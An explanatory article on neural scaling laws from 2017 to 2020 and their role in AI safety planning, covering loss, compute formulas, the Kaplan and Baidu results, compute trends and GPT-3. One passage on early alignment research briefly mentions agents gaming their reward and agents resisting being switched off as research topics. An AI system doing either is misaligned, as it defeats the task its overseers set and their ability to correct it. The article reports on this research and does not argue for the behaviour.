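# Neural scaling laws and the scaling hypothesis in AI safety strategy, 2020–2022

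## What a scaling law measures and why safety researchers came to care

Neural scaling laws are formulas that predict how well a neural network will perform from the resources used to build it, chiefly the size of the network, the amount of data and the amount of computation. The best known concern language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In January 2020 a team at OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, reported that the error of language models falls along smooth curves as these resources grow. Over the next two years some researchers drew a much larger conclusion, that enlarging known designs, with more data and computing power, is the main route to general intelligence. The essayist Gwern Branwen set out this view, known as the scaling hypothesis, in 2020. Many people in AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm, came to plan around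 some version of it, though other researchers thought it plainly wrong.

The dispute depended on a few technical quantities. None of them is difficult to understand, but people can easily confuse what the formulas predict with what they hope or fear the formulas imply.

### Tokens and loss

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, usually a word or part of a word. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues), an OpenAI paper from January 2020, used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A word in its collection of web pages averaged about 1.4 tokens.

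Training starts with a network whose parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, are set at random. A program feeds the network real text, compares its predicted probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the parameters to make that token slightly more probable. It repeats this over billions of tokens. Researchers call this stage pretraining because other kinds of training usually follow. The number of parameters, N, is the usual measure of a model's size.

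The score for this guessing game is the loss, or cross-entropy loss in full. It is the average penalty per token over a long text, and lower is better. Suppose the text runs "The capital of France is" and the next token is "Paris". If the model gave "Paris" a probability of one half, the penalty is 1 bit; at one eighth it is 3 bits, and at one in a thousand it is nearly 10. The penalty is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave the true token. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains it as the number of bits needed to record the token for someone who has the same model, so a better predictor is also a better compressor. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

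A model that spread its probability evenly over all 50,257 tokens would have a loss of 10.8 nats per token. A model with a loss of 3 nats is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Researchers call this number of tokens the perplexity, and it carries the same information as the loss.

The loss that matters for scaling laws is the loss on held-out text, which was not used in training. It depends on the choice of text and on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so a loss of 2.5 nats means little unless both are known. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, names this dependence as one of two obvious problems with comparing losses between companies.

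### Parameters, data and compute

The remaining quantities are the number of training tokens, D, and the training compute, C, which is the total count of arithmetic operations in the training run (FLOP, for floating-point operations). A simple approximation ties them together:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. The network uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition to process a token, which makes 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, which adds 4. The formula leaves out the work of relating each token to earlier ones in the passage, which Kaplan and colleagues judged small for the models they studied.

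Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹¹, or 6 × 10²¹, operations. A machine that sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 69 days. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, who led the 2020 study with Jared Kaplan and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic with him, said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations per training run. That upper limit is about 17,000 times the total in the example.

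The same compute budget could also train a 20-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens. Researchers have to find the split that gives the lowest loss by experiment, and the accepted answer changed in 2022.

### A power law by hand

In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies another by a fixed factor. Kaplan and colleagues found that, with ample data, loss was proportional to N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters. Doubling the parameters therefore multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, a cut of about 5 percent. Each further doubling cuts about 5 percent of the remaining loss.

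Halving the loss requires a factor k for which k^−0.076 = 1/2, so k = 2^(1/0.076), or a little over 9,000. The table applies the rule to a hypothetical model whose loss starts at 3 nats.

| Parameters multiplied by | Loss (nats per token) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 20 |
| 2 | 2.85 | 17 |
| 10 | 2.52 | 12 |
| 100 | 2.11 | 8.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.77 | 5.9 |
| 9,100 | 1.50 | 4.5 |

The returns in this table diminish severely. Going from 100 to 1,000 times the parameters costs far more than going from 1 to 10 and reduces the loss by less. But the returns are dependable, and they continue throughout the range of the fit. On a chart with logarithmic axes, where each gridline marks a tenfold increase, the curve becomes a straight line with slope −0.076. Much of the appeal is that a straight line is easy to extend. A laboratory can train a dozen cheap models, draw the line, and estimate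 the loss of an expensive model before paying for it.

The line cannot go on forever. Text is not fully predictable, even for a perfect reader: after "She was born in" many continuations are reasonable, and no amount of training will reveal which one the writer chose. Some loss always remains. Textbook versions of the law therefore add a floor, L∞, as in the form that Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives:

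L = L∞ + A × N^−α

Here A and α are constants fitted to the data, and only the excess above the floor follows the power law. Kaplan and colleagues fitted their curves without a floor and saw no sign of nearing one, though they knew it had to exist. They guessed that it was about 1.7 nats per token, the loss at which their curves for compute and data crossed. Beyond that point, the compute curve predicted a lower loss than the data curve allowed. They called the numbers at the crossing highly uncertain. If the guess was right for the imaginary model above, the loss in the last row of the table is unreachable, and the loss in the row before it is almost at the floor.

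The floor also affects how to interpret a small improvement in loss. Kaplan and colleagues imagined appending random tokens to every passage. This would raise the loss by an amount that no training could remove, but the model's skill on the real text would stay the same. The meaningful quantity is therefore the distance to the floor, and near the floor a drop of a few hundredths of a nat could reflect a sizable gain in skill. Nobody knows exactly where the floor is, and Zhao warns that an error in the floor also distorts the estimated exponent.

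The word "law" overstates how well these formulas are understood. Kaplan and colleagues conceded that they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of them, which made it hard to tell when to trust them. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) points out that the exponents can depend on how researchers prepare the data, and that even the shape of the formula may be an artifact of the fitting. A scaling law describes one combination of network design, data mixture and training method, and a better combination gives a different curve. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. No single fixed curve would predict such a break. Mowshowitz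 reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artifact. OpenAI admits that the sample is small, but Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the break.

### Three claims that people run together

Arguments about scaling often treat the following as one proposition:

- Loss falls predictably as models, data and compute grow.
- Useful abilities follow from lower loss.
- Scale is sufficient for general intelligence.

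The curves bear directly on the claim about loss, and there the evidence is strong within the range that researchers have tested.

The claim about abilities needs separate evidence. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues listed it as a question for further work. They suspected that steady curves might hide abrupt changes, writing, "Smooth quantitative change can mask major qualitative improvements." They compared this to economic growth, whose smooth total does not show which inventions lie behind it.

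Later work gives the claim partial support. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models with the same loss have similar abilities across a wide variety of tasks, even when their sizes and designs differ, provided that they trained on the same mix of data. It adds that ability does not always improve predictably, or even steadily, as loss falls. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 (39 percent). On the rest, scores jumped, fluctuated, showed no trend or got worse. The 39 percent figure measures predictability, so it excludes even tasks on which scores suddenly jumped. Some of the irregularity may also come from limited data. One reading-comprehension test showed no trend among models with similar losses, but a visible trend among models with a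 wider range of losses.

By 2026 there was a second reason to distinguish loss from ability. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect later training, especially reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and a reward signal strengthens whatever scored well. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of overall capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. A model with a lower loss can even score lower on capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but a capability score of only 137, according to figures in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

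This matters for safety policy as well as theory. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), writing as OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that developers should use loss as a shared measure to inform safety standards. Kaplan (2026), who led the 2020 work on scaling laws, replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He still considers loss an excellent research tool and good for forecasting how strong a model will be when pretraining ends, but he sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it because it does not reflect the reinforcement-learning stage.

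The strong form of the scaling hypothesis claims that scale is sufficient for general intelligence. Evidence that loss falls predictably is not evidence for this claim. Researchers fit the curves while holding the recipe fixed, so the curves cannot show whether some missing ingredient is necessary. They also don't show the loss at which a model could do original science or run a company. Mowshowitz reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, remarked of OpenAI's 2026 chart that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. A person could accept every fitted line from 2020 and still think that the models at the far end would be superb at predicting text and poor at much else. Settling the question requires looking at what larger systems can do.

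### Safety research before the curves

Three more terms recur. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, rather than something else its training happened to reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a common alignment method. People compare a model's outputs, a second network learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the model is then trained to produce outputs the second network scores highly. Transformative AI means AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Forecasters like the term because it avoids arguments over what counts as intelligence. Kaplan (2023), in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, told the US Senate that Anthropic existed because of a belief that AI would have effects on roughly that scale, perhaps beginning within a decade.

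Around 2019, much alignment research was theoretical or used small reinforcement-learning systems. Theorists asked how an idealized agent should reason about itself, or why it might resist being switched off. Experimenters used video games, simulated robots and small grid worlds to look for cases in which an agent collected its reward without doing the job. A few people had begun to try human feedback on language models, but it was far from obvious that language models were the systems to worry about. Researchers also had no good way to tell whether a line of work had five years to mature or fifty. A measurable driver of progress could help with both problems. If capability followed compute, trends in chip prices and spending would give a rough and uncertain timetable. If language models were what improved with scale, researchers could study current models as early versions of the dangerous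 ones, and test a safety method at several sizes to see whether it worked better or worse as models grew. Some of the people who would make these arguments were close to the work from the start. In their acknowledgments, Kaplan and colleagues thank Paul Christiano, who had helped to develop RLHF, Chris Olah, who studies the internal workings of neural networks, and Ajeya Cotra, who was soon to publish a long forecast of transformative AI based on compute.

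## Earlier evidence that bigger models and more data pay off, 2017–2019

Before the OpenAI team's 2020 work, researchers at Baidu and MIT had fitted similar curves to the errors of smaller neural networks. OpenAI's own staff had also measured how fast training runs were growing and how many chips a single run could put to good use. Most parts of the later argument had been published by the end of 2019.

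### Baidu's learning curves

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) at the Chinese search company Baidu measured how error falls as the training set grows. They studied machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. In each domain, they trained versions of a leading model on slices of the data, each about twice the size of the one before. For every slice, they searched for the model size that did best on held-out examples. The project used about 50 years of processor time.

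In every domain, the lowest error followed a power law once there was enough data. With less data, the models did no better than chance. The image classifiers needed roughly 25 pictures per class to beat it. The exponents mostly fell between −0.07 and −0.35, much shallower than the −0.5 or −1 that theorists had usually derived. The table shows how much extra data some of these exponents imply is needed to halve the error, ignoring any floor.

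| Task and measure of error | Exponent | Data multiplied by, to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word (loss) | −0.066 | 39,000 |
| Predicting the next character (loss) | −0.094 | 1,600 |
| Translation (wrong tokens) | −0.128 | 220 |
| Speech recognition (wrong characters) | −0.299 | 10 |
| Image classification (wrong labels) | −0.309 | 9 |
| Common theoretical prediction | −0.5 | 4 |

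The rows measure different kinds of error, so they are only loosely comparable. Even so, a reader in 2018 could fairly have concluded that scale helped least in language. Hestness and colleagues wrote that language models would need significantly more data to become significantly more accurate.

Their most surprising result was that better network designs lowered the curve, but nothing they tried made it steeper. Two very different kinds of word model had almost the same exponent. Increasing one of them from two layers to four made it about 1.5 percent worse, but it still improved by the same proportion with more data. Changing the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, lowered the curve for character models by about 5 percent and barely altered its slope.

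Design still matters. On a line as shallow as the one for character models, a design change that lowers loss by 5 percent helps as much as training on about 1.7 times as much data. In this case, though, the models trained with the better optimizer needed 8 to 11 times as many parameters. The evidence was also narrow because the language models were all recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer on which OpenAI built its GPT models.

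Researchers still disagree about what sets the slope. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) hypothesize that general features of current language models fix the exponents, while the details of data and design change only the coefficients, which set the height of the curve. They say this needs more testing and describe the mainstream view as the opposite, that the exponents reflect the statistical structure of the data. The Baidu results partly fit both accounts, because the slope hardly changed between designs but changed a great deal between domains.

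### One formula for model size and data

The Baidu team reported one curve for data and another for the best model size, but no formula that combined them. Such a formula was needed because more data helps only if the model is large enough to use it. In the team's speech experiments, a model with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours.

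Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, captured this with a single function. Leaving out a correction for models so poor that they are close to guessing, it is:

error ≈ a × D^−α + b × N^−β + c

D is the amount of data, N is the number of parameters, c is the floor, and the other letters are constants fitted to each task. If N stays fixed while D grows, the data term shrinks toward zero and the error levels off at b × N^−β + c, as it did for the small speech models.

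They tested the function on six image datasets and three collections of text, with 42 to 49 combinations of model and data size for each. A harder test was to predict the results of larger runs from smaller ones. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, they fitted the function using only models with up to a sixteenth of the full parameter count and up to an eighth of the data. Its predictions for the larger runs were off by 4.5 percent on average. In a similar test on Wikipedia articles, the average error was 0.5 percent. These predictions required only the small runs, whereas the Baidu team had needed a compute-intensive search over models at every scale.

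Rosenfeld and colleagues also worked out how to spend a fixed amount of computation. Training cost grows with N × D, so they looked for the cheapest combination that reaches a given error. It is the point at which

α × a × D^−α = β × b × N^−β

A budget is best split between data and parameters when one percent more of either reduces the error by the same amount. If one would reduce it more, the money should go there. OpenAI studied the same question for language models in 2020.

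Rosenfeld's thesis, *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021), describes OpenAI's findings as very similar to these in the one domain they share, and as confirming them at much larger scale. Both descriptions seem fair. The MIT group found the functional form first, but its largest language model had 41 million parameters and learned from 100 million words. The group also kept all other training settings constant, so it could not tell whether the formula would still hold after the retuning that large runs require.

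### How many chips a training run can use

A forecast of a model's loss is of limited use if training the model would take twenty years. Developers can shorten training by spreading it over many chips, but in 2018 nobody could predict how far that would work.

The limit comes from the way networks learn. For each example, the training program calculates which small change to the parameters would most reduce the loss. It averages these changes over a batch of examples to get a gradient, then takes one step in that direction. Different chips can handle different parts of the batch. Enlarging a small batch makes each step much more useful, because the average is mostly noise, but once the batch is very large the average is already close to the true direction and further examples add almost nothing.

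McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, proposed a measure of where one situation gives way to the other, which they called the gradient noise scale. In its simple form it is

B_noise = tr(Σ) / |G|²

where tr(Σ) is the total variance of the gradients from single examples and |G| is the length of the true gradient. The progress from one step with a batch of size B is then the greatest possible progress divided by 1 + B_noise/B. At B = B_noise a step achieves half the maximum. Over a whole run this gives a trade-off between time and computation:

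(steps / minimum steps − 1) × (examples / minimum examples − 1) = 1

If a language model needs at least 10,000 steps and at least 1 billion tokens to reach a target loss, the critical batch size is 1 billion divided by 10,000, or 100,000 tokens.

| Batch size (tokens) | Steps needed | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 110,000 | 1.1 billion |
| 100,000 | 20,000 | 2 billion |
| 1,000,000 | 11,000 | 11 billion |

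Moving from the first row to the second cuts the number of steps by more than four fifths and less than doubles the computation. Moving to the third cuts another 9,000 steps but multiplies the computation by five and a half.

McCandlish and colleagues compared the noise scale with critical batch sizes found by exhaustive trial. These averaged about 900 images for a small image classifier, 15,000 for ImageNet, 100,000 tokens for a language model and 3 million frames for an agent playing a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. The noise scale was usually right to within about a factor of ten, which is crude but far better than no estimate. It was about 50 percent too high for the language model and too low by a factor of ten for the Dota agent. Running the trials was not feasible for the full five-on-five game, so they treated the batch size already chosen by OpenAI's Dota team as a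 lower bound on the critical batch size.

The noise scale helped laboratories plan training runs. A laboratory could measure it with almost no extra computation during a single run, even an unfinished one with a small batch. The laboratory could then estimate how many chips would speed up the full run and how much computation they would waste. Without such a guide, researchers had trained both ImageNet classifiers and Atari agents for years with much smaller batches than they could have used.

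The noise scale also increased as the loss fell and was larger for harder tasks, a sign that the limit would rise. The noise scale for Dota was about a thousand times larger than for Atari games, while the number of training steps was greater by a smaller factor. The team suggested that much of the extra computation for more powerful models could perhaps run in parallel.

### The growth of training runs

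In May 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez reported in OpenAI's *AI and compute* that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about tenfold each year. The total increase was more than 300,000-fold. Doubling every two years, the traditional pace of Moore's law for computer chips, would have given a 7-fold increase over the same period.

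Their chart begins with AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the boom in deep learning, and ends with AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against themselves. They chose results that were fairly well known, used a lot of computation for their time, and had enough published detail to estimate how much. Where possible, they counted the operations in the network. Otherwise, they multiplied the number of chips by the training time, assuming the chips ran at about a third of their rated speed. The two methods agreed to within 10 percent for AlexNet, and for the other results they aimed to be within a factor of two or three.

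Errors of that size barely affect a trend that spans a 300,000-fold increase. The choice of systems is a bigger problem. Because the chart includes only systems that used a lot of computation, it tracks spending by the richest projects, which may be a poor guide to the field as a whole. The chart also mixes different kinds of measurement. OpenAI argued that the computation used to train a single model is the number that matters, yet one point on the chart, a search for better network designs, adds up the training of 12,800 separate small networks. The estimate for a translation system includes a rough multiplier of about 32, because the production version had used far more data than the published one.

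Carey (2018) argued in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that the growth could not last long either. Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero had cost around $10 million and that, after allowing for cheaper chips, the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. At that rate it would reach $200 billion, about 1 percent of US national income, in five or six years. A private company willing to spend $20 billion would reach its limit after about four. Specialized hardware might extend the trend by a few years, so Carey estimated that it could last at most 3.5 to 10 years.

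The trend ended well before money ran out. GPT-3, the largest neural network of its day, appeared in May 2020, about two and a half years after AlphaGo Zero. If computation had kept doubling every 3.4 months, GPT-3 would have used roughly 500 times as much as AlphaGo Zero. According to Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, it used twice as much. Later counts of the whole period also found slower growth.

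Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, cited the trend in computation in arguing that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might be near. Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, a post revised in February 2019, pointed out that it could equally suggest the reverse. If computation had grown faster than anyone realized, each unit of it had produced less progress than anyone realized, and the growth was less sustainable. In other sciences, Garfinkel noted, people nearly always treat rapidly rising inputs as bad news. I find no good answer to this in the OpenAI analysis, which did not measure what the extra computation achieved.

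### The bitter lesson and a reply

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued from history in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation had beaten methods that rely on human knowledge by a large margin. In his account, researchers plan as though computing power were fixed, which leaves building in expert knowledge as one of the few ways to improve a system. This helps for a while, but over a period slightly longer than a typical project, computation becomes much cheaper, and the hand-built knowledge makes the extra computation harder to use.

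Sutton drew his examples from several fields. In chess, a program using massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. Go programs succeeded in a similar way 20 years later, by combining search with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods outperformed systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and deep learning then relied even less on human knowledge. Sutton concluded that building machines around people's ideas of how they think eventually fails. He argued that researchers should build in only the methods, above all search and learning, that let machines make their own discoveries.

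Six days later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a rebuttal, *A Better Lesson*, which argued that AI still relied on human ingenuity, but in different places. People had designed the convolutional networks behind modern image recognition to recognize an object anywhere in the frame, and other people had assembled and labelled the training sets. Omissions in the design could lead to absurd errors. One network mistook a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign, which no person would do, because people know that stop signs are red. Brooks also objected to the growing computing demands. Training was becoming too expensive for university departments, Moore's law was slowing, and a self-driving car's computers needed about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain.

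Sutton and Brooks disagreed partly over what counts as built-in knowledge. Sutton had also mentioned convolution, as one of the very few notions that modern vision systems still needed. Baidu's curves suggest a way to measure the value of such a design, since a good one lowers the curve, and the drop can be expressed as the amount of extra data that would give the same improvement. Neither essay attempted such a measurement. Brooks was right about who would be able to pay for the computation, though the expense did not stop the largest companies. Sutton's history supports betting on methods that can use more computation, but it does not show how much a given increase would improve results, or that the networks of 2019 were already good enough.

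### Who noticed

In *Deep learning scaling is predictable, empirically* (2018), Adrian Colyer called the Baidu paper "a really wonderful study" that could affect company strategies, and credited Nathan Benaich's newsletter with drawing attention to it. Sutton's essay started an argument among AI researchers within days. Kat Bailey's *The Wrong Classroom* (2019) responded to essays by Sutton, Brooks and a third writer ten days after the first of the three appeared. In April, Michael Littman and Dave Ackley discussed the exchange in a podcast listed in AIhub's *Computing up* (2019).

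People concerned with AI risk paid most attention to the growth of computation. The forecasting group AI Impacts published a page on it, *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), within a day of OpenAI's analysis, and later published both Carey's and Garfinkel's posts. Carey also compared the trend with the computation needed to simulate a human brain for 18 years, and found that on a middling estimate the largest experiments would pass that mark within 3.5 years. OpenAI's analysis called for immediate work on safety and malicious use. There were also personal links between researchers. McCandlish and colleagues thanked Paul Christiano for initial ideas and Joel Hestness for comments on a draft.

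Safety planning did not shift until 2020, probably because nobody had yet connected the compute trend with the learning curves. The compute trend did not measure performance, and the learning curves measured it only for separate, fairly small systems on separate tasks. It was not obvious that a lower error at labelling photographs brought anyone closer to a dangerous machine. The 2020 laws related compute directly to the loss of a language model, and GPT-3 then showed that one such model could attempt many tasks. Before that, believing in scale required a good deal of faith. Branwen thought the idea was so unpopular, and so hard to prove in advance, that few organizations would change their research plans even after GPT-3.

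## The 2020 scaling laws for language models and GPT-3 as their test

Kaplan and colleagues tied computing power to the loss of a language model by training many transformers, which ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. The text came from web pages linked in Reddit posts with a score of at least 3, an easy way to find pages that somebody had thought worth reading. In a standard run, the model trained for 250,000 steps of about 524,000 tokens each, going through the full collection nearly six times.

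The team's results depended on which parameters they counted. A language model stores a table that turns each token of its vocabulary into a list of numbers, and in a small model this table can hold most of the parameters. Deep and shallow models of the same size seemed to perform differently when the team included the table in the count, but nearly all the models fell on one line when they left it out. N in their formulas is therefore the number of parameters outside the table.

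### Three laws and a joint one

Each of the basic laws holds when only one resource is scarce:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

The law for compute applies when the developer has chosen the best model size for the budget. C is compute in petaflop-days, where one petaflop-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. People remember the exponents rather than the large constants, which depend on the tokenizer and have no deeper meaning.

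| Scarce resource | Exponent | Cut in loss per doubling | Multiple needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 5.1% | 9,100 |
| Training tokens | 0.095 | 6.4% | 1,500 |
| Compute | 0.050 | 3.4% | 1 million |

Compute has the smallest exponent because it has to cover increases in both parameters and tokens. That row is the most relevant to forecasting costs, and it is discouraging because halving the loss would take a million times the compute, if the trend holds that far.

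When both the model and the dataset are limited, a joint law applies:

L(N, D) = [(N_c / N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c / D]^α_D

Here α_N and α_D are the exponents for parameters and data, and N_c and D_c are fitted constants. The data term vanishes when D is very large, leaving the law for parameters, and the parameter term vanishes when N is very large, leaving the law for data. The formula resembles the one that Rosenfeld and colleagues had found at MIT, but it has no constant term setting a minimum loss, and it raises the sum of the two terms to a power.

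The team's fit (α_N = 0.076, α_D = 0.103, N_c = 6.4 × 10¹³, D_c = 1.8 × 10¹³) shows how a shortage of data limits the gains from a larger model. A model with 1 billion parameters should reach a loss of 2.37 nats on 22 billion tokens but only 2.62 on 2.2 billion. Making it ten times larger would lower the loss by 0.25 with the larger dataset and by less than 0.08 with the smaller one. To prevent this, data has to grow roughly as N^0.74, so a model eight times as large needs about five times as much text. The Baidu researchers had instead found that data should grow faster than the model.

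The fit was poor for the smallest datasets, where one pass through the text took only 40 training steps. The team also did not vary the settings that discourage a network from memorizing its training text, and warned that better settings could change the results.

### Shape hardly matters

With the number of parameters fixed, the proportions of the network made very little difference to the loss. A transformer with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. The ratio of width to depth could vary by a factor of 40 with little effect on the loss.

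This result did much to make scale look like the thing to study, but people sometimes overstate it, because it concerns only the proportions of one kind of network, the transformer. The basic design still mattered. When Kaplan and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, the older recurrent design, the LSTMs did equally well on tokens near the start of a passage but fell behind on later ones, where a good guess requires using more of the preceding text.

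The laws also held for other kinds of text. The models had trained only on the Reddit-linked pages, but their loss on books and Wikipedia fell in parallel with their loss on those pages, with a nearly constant gap. A model's loss on other text depended almost entirely on its loss on the kind of text it was trained on, and not on how long it had trained.

### How to spend ten times the compute

The advice on model size came from the shape of the learning curves. For a model of size N after S steps, with a suitably large batch, the team fitted

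L(N, S) = (N_c / N)^0.077 + (S_c / S)^0.76

The N term is the loss the model would reach if training went on forever, and the S term is the extra loss from stopping early. Since compute is roughly 6 × N × (tokens per step) × S, a developer with a fixed compute budget can trade one term against the other. The loss is lowest when the S term is about a tenth of the N term (0.077 divided by 0.76). The best use of the budget is therefore to train a model that looks too big and stop while its loss is still about 10 percent above the level it would eventually reach.

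People usually trained a model until its loss was within about 2 percent of its final value. Compared with that practice, the new recipe uses 2.7 times as many parameters and less than a seventh as many steps, and it reaches the same loss with 65 percent less compute.

The best model size grows with the compute budget C as C^0.73. The learning-curve formula predicted an exponent of 0.71, and the team measured 0.73 directly. With ten times the compute, the best model therefore has 10^0.73, or about 5.4, times the parameters and trains on 10^0.27, or about 1.9, times the tokens. Nearly all the extra tokens can go into bigger batches, so the number of training steps barely rises. With enough chips, a developer could train a far larger model without waiting much longer.

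Kaplan and colleagues wrote that "big models may be more important than big data." Researchers at DeepMind overturned this advice in 2022 and recommended using much more data. However, a moderate mistake in model size wastes little compute. Kaplan's team estimated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the ideal size needs at most 20 percent more compute to reach the same loss.

### Images, video and mathematics

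In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (October 2020), Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues tested whether these results extended beyond English web pages. They converted other kinds of data into sequences of tokens and trained the same kind of transformer to predict the next token. The data consisted of about 100 million web images shrunk to very low resolution, 100 hours of video, pairs of images and captions, and mathematics problems that a program could generate in any quantity. In each domain the loss followed a power law plus a floor.

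| Domain | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for compute | Best model size grows as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language (no floor fitted) | 0.070 | 0.048 | C^0.73 |
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 0.24 | 0.19 | C^0.64 |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 0.13 | 0.10 | C^0.65 |
| Video | 0.24 | 0.14 | C^0.71 |
| Mathematics | 0.16 | 0.17 | C^0.69 |

The language exponents describe the whole loss and the others only the part above the floor, so the top row isn't strictly comparable with the rest. The last column impressed people most, because the best model size grew as roughly C^0.7 in every case the team examined. In hindsight this was weaker support than it seemed, since the experiments shared a team and much of their method. The group also cautioned that it had never trained a model with far fewer tokens than parameters, which is where its own advice would eventually lead.

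Henighan and colleagues interpreted the fitted floor as an estimate of the randomness in the data itself, and the loss above it as a measure of how far the model's probabilities were from the true ones. For 8 × 8 images, the floor was about 600 nats per image, and models with about a billion parameters came within a few nats of it. They had learned nearly everything there was to learn about images of that size. Reducing the gap to 1 nat would take about 1,900 petaflop-days. For 32 × 32 images, still smaller than a typical desktop icon, the same formula gives 2.7 × 10²⁶ petaflop-days, so getting that close to the floor is infeasible even though the loss improves smoothly with scale.

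A model may not need to reach the lowest possible loss to be useful, and one close to that floor may still be learning something useful. When the team trained the image models further to name the object in a picture, classification kept improving with model size along a power law, even among models whose loss on the original task had almost levelled off. The last small reductions in loss apparently reflected a good deal of information about what the pictures showed.

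The mathematics results were less favourable to scale. The team tested models on problems harder than any in the training set. Larger models did better, but only because they did better on problems like those in the training set. Small and large models with the same loss on the training distribution did about equally well on the harder problems, so size by itself did not improve generalization, at least for these models and problems.

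### GPT-3 as a test

GPT-3 came out in May 2020, four months after the scaling laws. It worked much like its predecessor, the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, so it was close to a pure test of scale. OpenAI's paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) lists the dimensions of eight models, each trained on 300 billion tokens. Those figures are enough to work out each model's training compute from C ≈ 6 × N × D.

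| Parameters | Layers | Compute (petaflop-days) |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 12 | 2.6 |
| 350 million | 24 | 7.3 |
| 760 million | 24 | 16 |
| 1.3 billion | 24 | 27 |
| 2.7 billion | 32 | 56 |
| 6.7 billion | 32 | 140 |
| 13 billion | 40 | 270 |
| 175 billion | 96 | 3,650 |

Training the largest GPT-3 model, the one usually called "GPT-3", took about 3.15 × 10²³ operations. A machine sustaining 10¹⁵ operations a second would have needed ten years, or about 3,600 petaflop-days. A standard training run for the largest model in the January study comes to about 14 petaflop-days, so GPT-3 used more than 250 times as much compute.

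At 3,650 petaflop-days, the January law for compute gives a loss of 1.76 nats per token. Henighan and colleagues later reported a curve fitted to the GPT-3 models themselves, L = (3.47 × 10⁸ / C)^0.048, which gives 1.73. The two values differ by about 2 percent after an extrapolation of more than two orders of magnitude. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-3 had a different mix of text and the January law assumes an ideal batch size. Even so, few forecasts in machine learning had looked as accurate over so large an extrapolation.

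GPT-3 was not quite a complete vindication of the scaling laws, for two reasons. First, it did not follow the January advice very closely, so its success could not show that the advice was right. For GPT-3's compute budget, the formulas give a model of very roughly 450 billion parameters, trained on fewer tokens. Second, GPT-3 used too little compute to reach the point where the laws had to fail. Kaplan and colleagues had estimated that their compute and data curves would cross at around 10,000 petaflop-days, give or take a factor of ten, and described that point as many orders of magnitude away. Within months, GPT-3 reached about a third of that compute with no visible levelling off. Even with the GPT-3 results, Henighan and colleagues could not meaningfully estimate the floor for language loss.

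### Few-shot learning

The loss curve behaved as forecast. What GPT-3 could do with that loss was the surprise.

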